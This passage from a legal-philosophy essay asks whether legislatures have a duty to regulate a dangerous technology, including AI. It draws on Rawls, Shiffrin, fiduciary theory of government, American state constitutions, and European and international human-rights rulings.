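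A harder question is whether a safety law is part of justice. Rawls thought that efficient measures for public health and safety serve interests everyone shares. But he also thought that a legislature should provide public goods beyond what justice requires only if citizens agree almost unanimously on how to pay for them, so that nobody has to pay for benefits they don't want. If safety from a dangerous technology were a good of this kind, like a nicer park, the companies that make the technology could block the law. This classification seems wrong, because the companies profit by exposing other people to a risk of death, and whether they may do so is clearly a question of justice.

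The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that citizens can carry out some of their moral duties to one another only through democratic law. In *Speaking Amongst Ourselves* (2017), she asks why even a fairly just society of well-meaning people would need law. Her answer starts from Rawls's idea that self-respect depends partly on how others treat us. Even if everyone has enough money and nobody commits crimes, she says, we also have to convey to one another that we regard each other as equal members of the society, because people could behave well out of fear or indifference.

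No individual can express this commitment alone. A citizen of the country of 100 million can't write to all the others, and if she did, she would be speaking only for herself. Her daily conduct doesn't make the commitment clear either, because she quite properly spends most of her time and money on her own family and friends. When citizens make a law together, they can express a commitment as a group and back it with action. Shiffrin concludes that democratic law is part of what justice requires, not just a useful means of achieving it.

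Shiffrin's account helps explain why a legislature would have reason to replace a private safety board run by the makers of the technology, even if the board worked as well as any law could. The legislature would have no reason to do so if only the number of deaths mattered, but on Shiffrin's account it also matters that the citizens have left it to the companies to decide how much each person's life is worth protecting.

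It is less clear how far Shiffrin's argument extends to safety. Her leading example is equal status, and a society insults people most obviously when it lets a danger fall on only a few of them. If the disaster could kill only the 2 million people who live near the factories, a legislature that did nothing would be telling them that they count for less. When the danger is the same for all 100 million people, doing nothing looks more like carelessness than contempt. Shiffrin also counts decisions by courts and agencies as democratic law, so her argument places the duty on the citizens as a group. A regulator could perhaps carry out much of it for them.

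### Which accounts need a right-holder

Only some of the liberal accounts still hold if no individual has even a moral claim to protection from the technology.

If the duty to protect rests on an exchange of protection for allegiance, the government owes protection to citizens who have kept their side of the bargain, and they have a claim-right to it in the ordinary sense. Gans says outright that protection is an individual right. On this account, anyone who denies the right also denies the duty.

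Locke's law of preservation can hold even if the people it benefits have no right to protection, because it requires the legislature to preserve society without making this a duty owed to society. But Locke also believed that individuals have natural rights to life, liberty and possessions, so he didn't need a duty without a right-holder and didn't set out to defend one.

Rawls said that natural duties are owed to persons generally, so they are directed, but towards everybody at once. A legislator who ignores the danger fails all of her fellow citizens, though none of them was owed a particular law. Shiffrin similarly holds that respect is due to each person, but it doesn't follow that any one person has a claim to a specific statute.

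West's account leaves open whether the duty depends on individual rights. She begins by asking what a good legislator would do, which doesn't require anyone to hold a right. But she also believes in constitutional rights to welfare, and she often describes the duty and the rights together.

### A charter of negative liberties

Many judges think that the U.S. Constitution contains no duty to protect. In 1982 the federal appeals judge Richard Posner called it "a charter of negative liberties" in a case about a woman killed by a man whom an Illinois mental hospital had released a year earlier. He wrote that the Constitution requires the state to let people alone but not to provide even basic law and order. McNaughton (2001), in *Positive Rights in Constitutional Law*, uses "negative rights view" for the theory that the Constitution guarantees only rights to be let alone by the state.

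There are two good reasons for this view. A court that ordered a legislature to control a dangerous technology would have to decide whether three months of tests were enough, and whether the money would be better spent on hospitals. Judges lack the expertise and the democratic mandate for these decisions. A duty to protect also gives the state a reason to interfere in people's lives. Pritchard (2022), in *Reviving DeShaney*, objects to courts using a clause meant to restrain coercive police power to hold governments liable for failing to use it.

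But the description is only roughly accurate. In 1986 the constitutional scholar David Currie broadly agreed with Posner, though he noted that the Supreme Court had found some positive duties in clauses that sound negative. For example, a state that prosecutes a poor person for a serious crime must provide a lawyer. Article IV also says that the United States "shall protect" each state against invasion. That duty is owed to states, so no individual holds the matching right.

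If Posner was entirely right, no court should order a legislature to pass a safety law, and perhaps the Constitution doesn't require one. Legislators could still have a moral duty to act, just as parents have to feed their children whether or not a constitution mentions it. The framers could also have thought that legislators had a duty to protect people and that voters should enforce it. The negative view doesn't suggest that a safety law would be improper either, since Congress already regulates medicines, aircraft and reactors.

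### The libertarian objection

The libertarian argument is moral, so it needs a different answer. Libertarians hold that government exists to protect people's rights, mostly rights against force and fraud, and has no further duty to make life safer.

Randy Barnett, a libertarian legal theorist, thinks that a society may impose heavy regulations on people who have all agreed to them, as residents of a private housing development do. But he argues that a country is too large for everyone to agree, and too hard to leave for staying to count as consent, so its government should mainly protect individual liberties, including property and freedom of contract. Barnett reaches this view by imagining free adults entering society and asking what they would give up. In *Restoring the Right Constitution?*, a review of Barnett's book, Peñalver (2007) objects that nobody becomes a free adult without years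 of care they did not choose. Peñalver argues that if justice also includes obligations to the community, a government may sometimes be required to act on them.

Libertarians also disagree about how much the state must do. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the police in *Castle Rock* and called protection "the very thing we created government in the first place to provide". Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a state which stops people from enforcing their own rights must compensate them, and that the natural way to do so is to protect them. His argument resembles the one about the dynamite in the shed. These libertarians accept that the state has a duty to protect people, and the disagreement is about which threats the duty covers.

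Suppose an asteroid, rather than a technology, had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and a defence would cost $20 per person per year. An asteroid violates nobody's rights, so a strict libertarian would say that the legislature has no duty to build the defence, and perhaps no right to tax people for it. Locke's law of nature would require the defence. Most people would side with Locke here, which counts against the libertarian view.

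The dangerous technology is different because people make and sell it. A libertarian can say that the state should leave its users alone, since they have arguably accepted the risk, but the 40 million nonusers have not accepted it. Whether selling the technology violates the nonusers' rights depends on how likely a harm must be before it is wrong to impose the risk, a question Nozick found very hard to settle. If selling it does violate their rights, libertarian theory itself supports a duty to protect them.

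A libertarian could still prefer lawsuits to regulation. If the companies had to pay for every death, they would have a reason to prevent deaths. But at $10 million per death, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. Suppose each of the five companies is worth $100 billion and has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing the disaster. Since a company can't lose more than it is worth, its expected loss is only $20 million a year, so it has little reason to spend $300 million on tests that would save the public $2 billion. A libertarian who thinks victims are owed compensation should therefore want the legislature to make the companies prove in advance, through insurance or some other means, that they could pay.

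## The legislature as trustee for the public

John Locke thought that legislators must preserve society, and that their power comes with duties because it is entrusted to them. In section 149 of the *Second Treatise*, he called the power to make law "only a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". A fiduciary is someone entrusted with power to be used for others, such as a trustee, a guardian or a company director. Fiduciaries usually have a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to use the power against the people it is meant to serve, and a duty of care, which requires them to use it competently. Some fiduciaries also have duties that no particular person can claim, so if legislators are fiduciaries, they may have to control a dangerous technology even if no citizen has a right to a protective law.

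### From Locke to the modern theory

Locke thought that people give power to a legislature for a purpose, and that the purpose limits the power. If the legislature clearly neglects or opposes that purpose, it forfeits the trust, and the people may take the power back and give it to someone else. Since neglect is enough, a legislature can break the trust by doing nothing. Few people would overthrow a government for failing to pass a safety law, but voting it out is a milder form of the same remedy.

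In *Fiduciary Government*, Evan Criddle, Evan Fox-Decent and colleagues describe the modern theory as the idea that public officials have powers and obligations comparable to those of agents and trustees. They say it has attracted scholars who see shortcomings in social contract theories. Fox-Decent, a legal theorist at McGill University, argued in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011) that a state has fiduciary duties because it has power over people who are vulnerable to it, whether or not they agreed to that power. Parents have similar power over children who did not appoint them. Criddle, an American law professor, applied fiduciary ideas to government agencies in 2006. He and Fox-Decent later used them to explain what states owe people under international human rights law.

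Their version still gives individuals rights, because they think the state owes its duties to each person under its power. Someone who denies that individuals have any claim to protection would have to reject it.

The American law professor Scott Bauries argues in *The Education Duty* (2012) that a legislature's fiduciary duties "run to the polity as a whole". He adds in *Escaping State Constitutional Duty* (2023) that the people, as a single body, both create the trust and benefit from it. A citizen can belong to that body without being individually entitled to anything in particular.

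He also thinks this relationship depends on consent, though only to the system of government. People who voted for the losing side consent by continuing to live under the result. This is a weaker basis than Fox-Decent's for protecting children and people not yet born, who are vulnerable to the legislature's decisions but haven't consented to anything.

### Lifeboats

A trust normally needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify. In 1804 an English judge refused to uphold a gift that the Bishop of Durham was to spend on whatever "benevolence and liberality" he chose, because there was nobody in whose favour a court could order him to carry it out. Charitable trusts are the main exception.

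Suppose a woman leaves $10 million to trustees to run lifeboats on a dangerous coast. No sailor has a right to a boat at any particular harbour, and many of the people the boats will rescue haven't yet gone to sea. If the trustees leave the money in the bank for ten years, they have broken their duty, even if nobody drowned. They can't excuse themselves by saying no sailor had a claim. In England and most American states, the attorney general can sue them on the public's behalf.

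A legislature that ignores a dangerous technology is in much the same position as these trustees. Someone who thinks every duty has a matching right could say that the public holds the right against the trustees, but then the public could also hold one against the legislature.

The comparison with a trustee is less helpful about enforcement. No officer has the job of suing a legislature for failing to pass a law, and state attorneys general usually defend the legislature's laws in court. Federal prosecutors can charge an official who takes bribes with depriving the public of honest services, so a public officer already enforces part of the duty of loyalty. Nobody has a similar power over legislators who are honest but careless. The judge in the Bishop of Durham's case might have said that a trust without an enforcer is no trust, but he was deciding whether a gift was valid, and the money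 could go to the dead person's family if it wasn't. A legislature keeps its power even if nobody can supervise it, which seems to strengthen the case for the duty.

### What state constitutions require

American state constitutions contain explicit duties to legislate. By Bauries's count, all 50 oblige the legislature in some way to provide for education. Minnesota's, for example, makes it "the duty of the legislature" to establish a general and uniform system of public schools. Some provisions are much weaker. Vermont's constitution provides only that towns "ought" to have enough schools. After the Supreme Court outlawed school segregation in 1954, Alabama added a clause denying any right to education at public expense.

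Most of these education clauses don't mention individuals. Bauries thinks that only North Carolina's constitution unambiguously gives people a right to education. State courts have often said that pupils have such a right anyway, but he found that no state supreme court had ever ordered a remedy for an individual pupil under an education clause. Idaho's supreme court held the school system unconstitutional and left the legislature to fix it. Dissatisfied, the plaintiffs sued the justices in federal court, without success. Bauries concludes that these cases were really about a duty to the public.

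Bauries mentions other duties, such as North Carolina's duty to care for orphans and Wyoming's to encourage virtue and temperance. Idaho's constitution requires the legislature to pass the laws needed to protect livestock from infectious disease. This duty closely resembles a duty to regulate a dangerous technology, because a rancher who brings in sick cattle endangers other ranchers' herds. The clause gives no rancher an express right to a quarantine law.

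In *Castle Rock*, the Supreme Court accepted that police officers could have a duty to protect people who have no right to demand it. The state constitutions show that American law can also place such a duty on legislatures, but they do so subject by subject. The US Constitution contains few duties to act, and Bauries finds none that expressly requires Congress to pass legislation, though Congress arguably has to provide salaries for the president and judges. Any argument that Congress must control a dangerous technology therefore has to rely on the general idea of a trust, which is more open to dispute than an express duty like the one in Idaho's clause about cattle.

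### Care, not results

Many education clauses require schools to be "adequate", "efficient" or "thorough", and people have sued in nearly every state over what these words mean. In 1989 Kentucky's highest court held that an "efficient" system must give every child seven capacities, including enough grounding in the arts to appreciate his or her cultural heritage. Illinois's constitution calls for "high quality" schools, but the state's supreme court refused to decide whether Illinois had them. Bauries reports that about a third of the state courts that heard such cases dismissed them as unsuitable for judges to decide, and that several studies found no significant relationship between how strongly a clause was worded and which side won.

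Bauries thinks courts should stop trying to measure the schools and ask whether the legislature took care. He borrows the test from company law, where judges usually leave directors' decisions alone if the directors informed themselves and could rationally believe that they were acting in the company's interest. Suppose all the evidence before a board shows that a merger will bankrupt the company, and the directors approve it anyway. He thinks a court should overrule them even if the minutes record that they considered the evidence carefully, because no rational person could have made that decision on that evidence.

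Under this approach, someone who sues over the schools has to show that the legislature did nothing about obvious needs, ignored important available information, or made a decision that the information couldn't support. If the legislature rejected a study of what good schools would cost, its lawyers would have to give a principled reason in court. If the reason was poor, voters would at least know about it.

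This respects the legislature's freedom to choose among reasonable laws, which natural law theorists call determination. But Bauries prefers as a remedy an order against using the defective law. A state always has some school system for a court to suspend, but if a legislature has ignored a dangerous technology, there is no law to suspend, and a court could only declare that the legislature had failed.

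Company law may also be too lenient a model. Investors can own shares in 100 companies, so they can withstand the failure of one and often want directors to take risks. They can also sell their shares, whereas citizens usually have only one country and can't easily leave it. The traditional standard for trustees, which requires the care of a prudent person dealing with someone else's property, seems a better fit when a mistake could kill a million people.

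### How judges avoid these duties

Bauries complains that state judges often use "escape devices" to avoid deciding whether a legislature has done its duty. The term comes from the law on which state's rules govern a dispute. For example, a judge who dislikes the rule for car accidents might treat the case as a dispute over a rental contract, so that another state's law applies.

Courts have sometimes declined to enforce a legislature's constitutional duty by treating it as only advice. When Tennessee prosecuted John Scopes for teaching evolution, he argued that the legislature had broken its constitutional duty "to cherish literature and science". The state's supreme court held in 1927 that the clause was too vague for any court to enforce. Courts have also held that a clause has no effect until the legislature passes a law to implement it. In 1973 Pennsylvania's governor tried to stop a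 private company from building a tower at the Gettysburg battlefield, citing a new amendment that made the state trustee of its natural resources. He lost in the state's supreme court because the legislature had not passed such a law. This rule lets a legislature escape a duty to act by not acting. The same court gave the amendment much more force in 2017, when it held that the state's duties as trustee need no further legislation.

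Judges can also find a violation and then withdraw. Ohio's supreme court held in 1997 that the state's school funding was unconstitutional and told the legislature to create a new system without saying what it should contain. The case returned to the court several times, and in 2003 the court ended its involvement without finding that the legislature had complied.

Bauries objects that judges are also fiduciaries. The public has entrusted them with deciding disputes, and voters need court rulings to assess how well legislators have performed. A judge who avoids a hard case to protect the court's reputation puts the court's interests above the public's.

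This seems right about courts that refuse to look at the evidence at all, but less convincing about courts that decline to write the remedy, since judges have no force of their own and a legislature may ignore them. Alabama's legislature resisted a school ruling for almost a decade, and the state's supreme court then dismissed the whole case. Bauries himself calls words such as "adequate" hopelessly indeterminate.

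Courts can enforce a legislature's duty more easily when it is worded precisely. In 1996, Florida's supreme court refused to decide whether the state made "adequate provision" for schools. Florida then strengthened the clause, and a 2002 amendment limited classes to 18, 22 or 25 pupils per teacher, depending on the grade. A court can check those limits without deciding what counts as adequate.

### What care would require

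The duty of care may require a legislature to investigate a danger before the evidence justifies a law. Suppose the legislators in the country of 100 million people think there is only a 10% chance that the technology is dangerous. The law requiring three months of safety tests would still cost $1 billion a year, but its expected benefit would fall from $8 billion to $800 million, so they shouldn't pass it yet.

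Suppose legislators are right not to pass a law yet because they honestly doubt the danger, but a study costing $100 million would settle the question. If there is a 10% chance that the study would lead to a law that leaves the country $7 billion a year better off, the study is worth an expected $700 million for each year the law would be in force. Legislators who refused to pay for it would be careless, because their doubt justifies delaying the law but they still have a duty to find out whether it is needed.

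Legislators, like trustees, need independent advice. The trustees of a lifeboat service shouldn't rely only on an engineer who works for the boatbuilder. The people who best understand a new technology often work for its makers, so a careful legislature would listen to them and also pay for independent experts.

The legislature should then give reasons for its decision. If the study finds that the danger is real and the legislature still does nothing, it should be able to explain why, perhaps because the tests would delay cures that save more lives. If it has no explanation, it resembles the directors who approved the ruinous merger.

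Finally, the legislature has to keep reviewing its decision as the technology changes. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that trustees of a pension plan have a continuing duty to monitor its investments, so choosing well at the start isn't enough. Three months of tests might suit this year's version of a technology but miss the dangers of the next one. The legislature has to review a decision not to regulate for the same reason.

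The duty of care doesn't guarantee a good law, or any law. A legislature could fulfill the duty and reasonably conclude that existing rules are enough. It could also hold hearings for show. Bauries hopes journalists would expose this, and they might, if they understood the subject well enough to notice.

### Natural resources

American law already treats states as trustees of some natural resources. Under the public trust doctrine, a state holds its navigable waters and the land beneath them in trust for the public. In 1892 the US Supreme Court held that Illinois could take back the bed of Chicago's harbour, which its legislature had granted to a railroad. In an 1896 case about game birds, the Court said that a legislature has a duty to pass laws preserving what it holds in trust, though it overruled that decision in 1979.

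Some environmental lawyers want to extend the doctrine. *Nature's Trust Paradigm for a Sustaining Economy* presents government as the trustee of crucial natural resources, with a duty to protect them in the climate emergency. Courts have been more cautious. In *Chernaik v. Brown* (2020), the plaintiffs argued that Oregon had a fiduciary duty to protect resources including the atmosphere. The Oregon Supreme Court declined to extend the doctrine that far or to give the state all the duties of a private trustee, though the chief justice dissented. In 2012 a federal court in Washington, D.C., rejected a similar claim against the national government, partly because the U.S. Supreme Court had treated the doctrine as a matter of state law.

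The public trust doctrine covers a dangerous technology only if it threatens something the state holds in trust. A technology that could poison rivers might qualify, but one that kills people directly is harder to include, because the state doesn't hold people in trust. It would be odd if a legislature had to protect rivers but not people. That is a reason to look for a broader duty to protect people, but it doesn't show that this doctrine contains one.

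Some supporters of the fiduciary theory dislike the extension. Robert Natelson, who has written a great deal about the theory's history, complains in the Independence Institute's *The Constitution was adopted amid a belief* that environmentalists "hijacked" the term "public trust" to restrict private citizens. He thinks the founders used the term to mean that governments must meet fiduciary standards.

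### Whether the comparison with private law holds

The legal scholars Gary Lawson and Guy Seidman argued in a 2017 book that the US Constitution is a fiduciary document. The book's title comes from James Iredell, an early Supreme Court justice, who called the Constitution "a great power of attorney". According to Law & Liberty's *Getting to the Essence of the 1787 Document*, they think readers have to know what kind of document the Constitution is before they can understand what it means.

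In *Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism*, Bray and Miller (2020) object that scholars in this field read Plato and Locke too literally. Locke could call government a trust without meaning that private law applies, just as people call a ruler the father of his country. They also argue that these scholars are mistaken about how to identify fiduciary relationships and what fiduciary law requires. A review in Jotwell emphasises their worry about anachronism. The law of trusts may be about as old as the Constitution, but much of what people now call fiduciary law developed in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

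These are serious objections to the claim that the framers imposed enforceable fiduciary duties on Congress. They matter less for the states, some of which put the idea in writing. Georgia's constitution calls public officers "the trustees and servants of the people". But Bauries accepts that purely declaratory language doesn't impose an obligation by itself, so even Georgia's clause depends on the fiduciary theory to create a duty. The objections matter least to the moral claim that people with power over others should use it loyally and carefully, which doesn't depend on what anyone thought in 1787. *Fiduciary Principles and the State* (2019) defends a similarly modest position, that private law can help with public problems that have a similar structure but doesn't explain why governments are legitimate.

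The analogy is still loose. A court can remove a trustee who does nothing, and a trustee can't rewrite the terms of the trust to suit himself. Some scholars also deny that the duty of care is distinctively fiduciary, since drivers and surgeons have to take care too. Bauries replies that fiduciaries have this duty even if others do too. That is reasonable, but it suggests that legislators could have a duty of care simply because their decisions can get people killed. The comparison with trustees would then be helpful but not essential.

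Another objection is that the public doesn't have a single interest for a trustee to serve. Patients whom a technology could cure want it now, and people who never use it would rather have it tested first. Bauries says the legislature owes its duty to the people as one body, but this doesn't settle which group to favour. Trustees face similar conflicts. If a man leaves his widow the income from a fund and his children whatever remains when she dies, she wants a high income now and they want the fund to grow. The trustee has to consider both interests fairly, though more than one decision may be fair. Patients and nonusers also both benefit if the legislature learns how dangerous the technology is.

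The conflict is more worrying if judges enforce the duty of loyalty, because almost any law helps some people more than others. Bauries suggests that the Supreme Court may have been enforcing something like this duty in the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), which struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. A judge enforcing the duty this way could strike down a safety law because it protects large companies, which can afford the required tests, from small ones that can't. The theory isn't clearly left-wing or right-wing. According to Balkinization's *Fiduciary Creep* (2020), it seems to have drifted from right to left after Donald Trump's election, and judges with very different aims could find it useful.

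## The reply that someone does hold a right

Under the trustee theory, legislators owe a duty to the public as one body. A simpler explanation is that each citizen has a right to life, which the state has to protect, so the legislature must control a technology that could kill its citizens. On this view, each of the country's 100 million people holds a right, so there is no need to look for a duty without a right-holder.

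The US Supreme Court rejected this reading of the Constitution in *DeShaney*, but most other countries recognize some version of the right to protection. Human rights lawyers call the state's duty to protect people, beyond not harming them itself, a positive obligation. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 countries have joined, provides that every human being has the right to life and that "this right shall be protected by law". Read literally, this clause requires states to legislate to protect an individual right.

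### Two duties in European human rights law

The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, has set out in some detail what states must do. It distinguishes a state's duty to protect a particular person from its duty to have proper rules for everyone.

In the 1980s a London schoolteacher called Paul Paget-Lewis became obsessed with one of his pupils, Ahmet Osman. In 1988 he shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father. The family complained that the police had ignored the warning signs. In *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that the police sometimes have a duty to protect a person from a criminal. The duty arises when they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified individual, and they break it if they don't take reasonable steps within their powers. The court limited the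 duty in this way to avoid placing an impossible burden on the police. It found no breach because, in its view, there was no decisive stage at which the police should have known that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk.

Joshua DeShaney would have had a much stronger case under this test than he had before the US Supreme Court. But the test is of little use to people in the country of 100 million, because nobody can identify the victims in advance and a danger that may not arrive for centuries is hardly immediate.

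The other duty better suits those who reply that someone does hold a right. In the early 1990s Maşallah Öneryıldız lived with his family in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. An expert report warned the authorities about the tip in May 1991, but they made no real effort to remove the danger. In April 1993 methane exploded there, killing nine of his relatives and, according to E-Law Resources' *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, 39 people in all.

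In *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life gives the state a "primary duty" to have laws and an administration that effectively deter threats to life. This duty applies even if nobody knows in advance who will die. For dangerous activities, public or private, the rules must cover licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision, and must fit the activity's special features and the level of risk to human lives.

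Turkey had objected that, on such reasoning, merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory could count as a violation of the right to life. The judges replied that the remoteness of a risk affects whether the state did enough, not whether the right applies. This seems sensible. Everyone who lives near an airport has a right to decent aviation rules, and a country with such rules hasn't violated that right.

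The duty to have rules existed before the explosion, but Öneryıldız went to court after it, when his relatives had died and he could cite an expert report. The final judgment came eleven years after the deaths. For a technology that might kill a million people in an afternoon, a right that works this way would mostly provide compensation to the survivors.

### A danger to everybody

To use the right earlier, somebody has to persuade a court to hear a complaint about a risk that everyone shares. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, together with four members in their eighties, tried this with climate change, arguing that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming and that heatwaves are especially dangerous for women of their age. In 2017 a government department refused to consider their request, saying that they were pursuing the general public interest. In 2018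 a Swiss federal court said that women over 75 weren't the only people affected by climate change. Tamlyn Hunt lost in Hawaii for much the same reason.

In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights was concerned that its test for who counts as a victim of climate change could be too loose or too strict. The European Convention on Human Rights doesn't allow an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring on the public's behalf. If exposure to climate change were enough to make someone a victim, nearly anybody could sue, and judges would end up supervising general policy. If the test were too strict, even an obvious government failure might never reach a court.

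The judges decided that an individual must show both a high intensity of exposure and a pressing need for individual protection. The four women did not meet this test. Three of them had supplied medical records and described how heatwaves affected them, but the judges thought that the measures available in Switzerland and the women's own reasonable precautions could relieve the problem.

To bring the case, the association had to be lawfully established, exist to defend people's human rights, and be genuinely representative of people under threat, but it didn't have to show that any member would qualify as a victim. It won. The judges found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, which they read as including a right to effective protection from the serious effects of climate change. They held that a state's main duty is to adopt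 and apply regulations capable of reducing the danger. Switzerland had set no overall limit on its emissions and had missed its earlier targets.

Each of the four women has a right to protection even though she lacks the power to sue over it, a distinction Hohfeld would have drawn. The judges let a representative body enforce the right because they needed some way to limit the number of cases. Without this distinction the result looks odd, because joining an association doesn't make someone a victim. *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR's Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* (Sefkow-Werner, 2025) contrasts the high threshold for individuals with the mostly formal criteria for the association.

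People who fear a new technology can't simply rely on the Swiss women's case. The judges stressed the special features of climate change, including the strong evidence that heat already kills people. They held that the right to life applies only when a threat is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, with some closeness in time and place. People would have difficulty meeting that test for a technology that has killed nobody.

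Enforcement was also light, since the judges left Switzerland to choose its own measures under the supervision of other European governments. In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might wipe out humanity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

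1. Advanced AI might cause human extinction, though experts disagree about how likely this is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to put off preventing serious or irreversible damage.
3. The principle belongs to general international law and isn't limited to the environment.
4. It requires states to act, and doesn't merely excuse them when they do.
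5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials, and precaution is part of this obligation when a threat is grave but uncertain.
6. So states must regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The first premise requires very little, since few people claim to know that the chance is zero. It may require too little, because many things can't be ruled out. In 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, on which the three scholars rely, required "plausible indications" of a risk. The scholars can reasonably answer that warnings from many leading AI researchers are plausible indications.

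The third premise is much more doubtful. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. Druzin and his co-authors cite this contrary evidence and answer it with treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and with EU court decisions that applied the principle to public health. These sources show that the principle is spreading to new subjects, but not that it already covers every subject.

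The fourth premise has a gap. The best-known statement of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, bars states from using uncertainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. States can still give other reasons, such as the benefits they would lose. The international lawyer James Crawford reads the principle as justifying precautionary rules but not requiring them. The scholars' argument is stronger when they connect precaution with due diligence, the effort one can expect of a responsible government. A government that ignored plausible signs of a catastrophe wouldn't be making that effort.

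At one point they go further and suggest that companies shouldn't sell AI products until they fully understand the possible adverse effects. Few companies could meet that standard, and the scholars concede that shifting the burden of proof in this way lacks enough international support.

Their case is strongest on the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, said in a 2019 commentary that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that they can violate the right even if nobody dies. But one of the article's examples gives weaker support. Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia was failing to protect them from a rise in sea level expected in ten to fifteen years. The committee considered the threat but found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act, though it did find violations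 of other rights. A government wanting to delay AI regulation could cite the same decision.

If the fifth premise is sound, the argument needs the precautionary principle only when scientists dispute whether a threat exists. In the country of 100 million, where everybody knows that the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, a citizen could rely on the right to life alone.

The two halves of the argument also involve different right-holders. Environmental treaties mainly create obligations between states, so a state that breaches a duty of precaution may wrong other countries without wronging any particular person. The right to life gives each person a claim against the state. Someone who rejected individual rights could therefore still accept much of the first half.

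### The World Court on private companies

In July 2025, a few months after the article appeared, the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gave its opinion on what states must do about climate change. According to Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025), the judges recognised that states must prevent significant harm to the environment, which requires adequate laws and enforcement, and must cooperate with one another. Both duties belong to customary law, so they bind even states that have joined no climate treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) notes that this matters because countries can leave the treaties, as the United States left the Paris Agreement.

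The judges also held that a state may be responsible for a lack of due diligence if, for example, it hasn't made the laws and rules needed to limit private companies' emissions, in a passage quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). According to HSF Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world*, a law firm's account of the opinion, the wrong is the breach of the duty, not the emission itself. A claimant must prove causation to obtain reparation, but not to establish that the state is responsible.

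This supports the step from due diligence to legislation better than anything Druzin and his co-authors could cite when they wrote. It treats a missing law as a possible breach of international law, whether or not anyone can trace a particular death to it. It also fits awkwardly with the idea that every such duty rests on an individual's right. The judges treated some of the climate obligations as *erga omnes*, meaning that a state owes them to the international community as a whole. That gives the community a kind of collective right, though states hold it rather than people.

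The opinion isn't binding, and it concerned the climate. Anyone applying it to AI would have to argue that the duty to prevent harm across borders covers AI as well as pollution. The argument is plausible, since a family killed by a neighbouring country's technology is harmed as badly as one killed by its pollution, but no international court has accepted it.

### The United States and Article 6

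A simpler argument relies only on the Covenant, which the United States ratified in 1992. Article 6 protects the right to life. On this argument, if the government can foresee that AI may kill people and doesn't adopt adequate measures to prevent it, it violates Article 6 even before anyone dies. Adequate measures would include at least the kinds of rules that the European judges listed in the rubbish tip case.

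Foreseeability is easier to establish than it may seem. The White House's 2023 update to its strategic plan for AI research mentioned "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence" (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). A government can't easily call a danger unforeseeable after listing it in a plan. But knowing that a danger is possible is different from having enough evidence to act, and the committee hasn't explained how likely a threat must be before it counts as reasonably foreseeable.

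The committee thinks that a state must protect people abroad from activities on its territory that directly and foreseeably threaten their lives. The United States rejects this, but the dispute about jurisdiction matters less than it seems, because a technology that could kill everybody would also threaten people in the United States, and the government would owe them the same protection. The United States has also disputed how far the Covenant makes it responsible for private companies, and that objection is much more damaging. If it is correct, nobody can use Article 6 to demand rules for companies.

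Hardly anyone could enforce the duty. The United States never joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the committee, and when the Senate approved the Covenant, it declared that the main articles are not directly enforceable in American courts. Another government could complain if it, like the United States, had accepted the procedure for complaints between states, and if it was willing to strain relations with Washington. Even then, the committee could only make recommendations.

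After Jessica Gonzales, the mother in *Castle Rock*, lost in the Supreme Court, she went to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which found in 2011 that the United States had violated her daughters' right to life by failing to protect them. The commission could only recommend changes, and the Supreme Court's ruling still stands. The commission's finding is therefore little help to a lawyer seeking a court order, though it can help legislators understand what they owe people.

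### Whether anyone has a right against a small risk

A treaty can create a legal right that has no moral basis, so the law doesn't settle whether people have a moral right to protection from small risks. In the country of 100 million, each person's yearly chance of dying in the disaster is 1 in 100,000.

If every risk of death violated a right, ordinary driving would violate rights. In the United States about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven, so a ten-mile trip has roughly a 1 in 8 million chance of killing somebody. Few people think a careful driver violates the rights of everyone she passes. But if no small risk violates a right, the makers of the technology violate nobody's rights when they impose a small risk on everyone in the country, even though the technology is expected to kill 1,000 people a year.

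One proposal is that people have a right against any yearly risk above some threshold, perhaps 1 in 20,000, and no right against smaller ones. Any particular number will seem arbitrary, though legislatures have to choose speed limits too. A more serious problem is that risks add up. Ten technologies, each with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, together give each person a risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is twice the threshold, although no single maker has crossed it. A citizen might then have no complaint against any one company but a good one against the legislature, which is the only body that could control the total.

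The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in 2003 that people have a right not to be exposed to risks, but others may override it when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving is such a system, because most of us gain from a world with cars and impose about as much risk as we bear. The technology is fair to the 60 million people who use it if it benefits them enough. The 40 million who don't use it face 400 expected deaths a year, and they have a complaint unless they gain in some other way, such as from cures.

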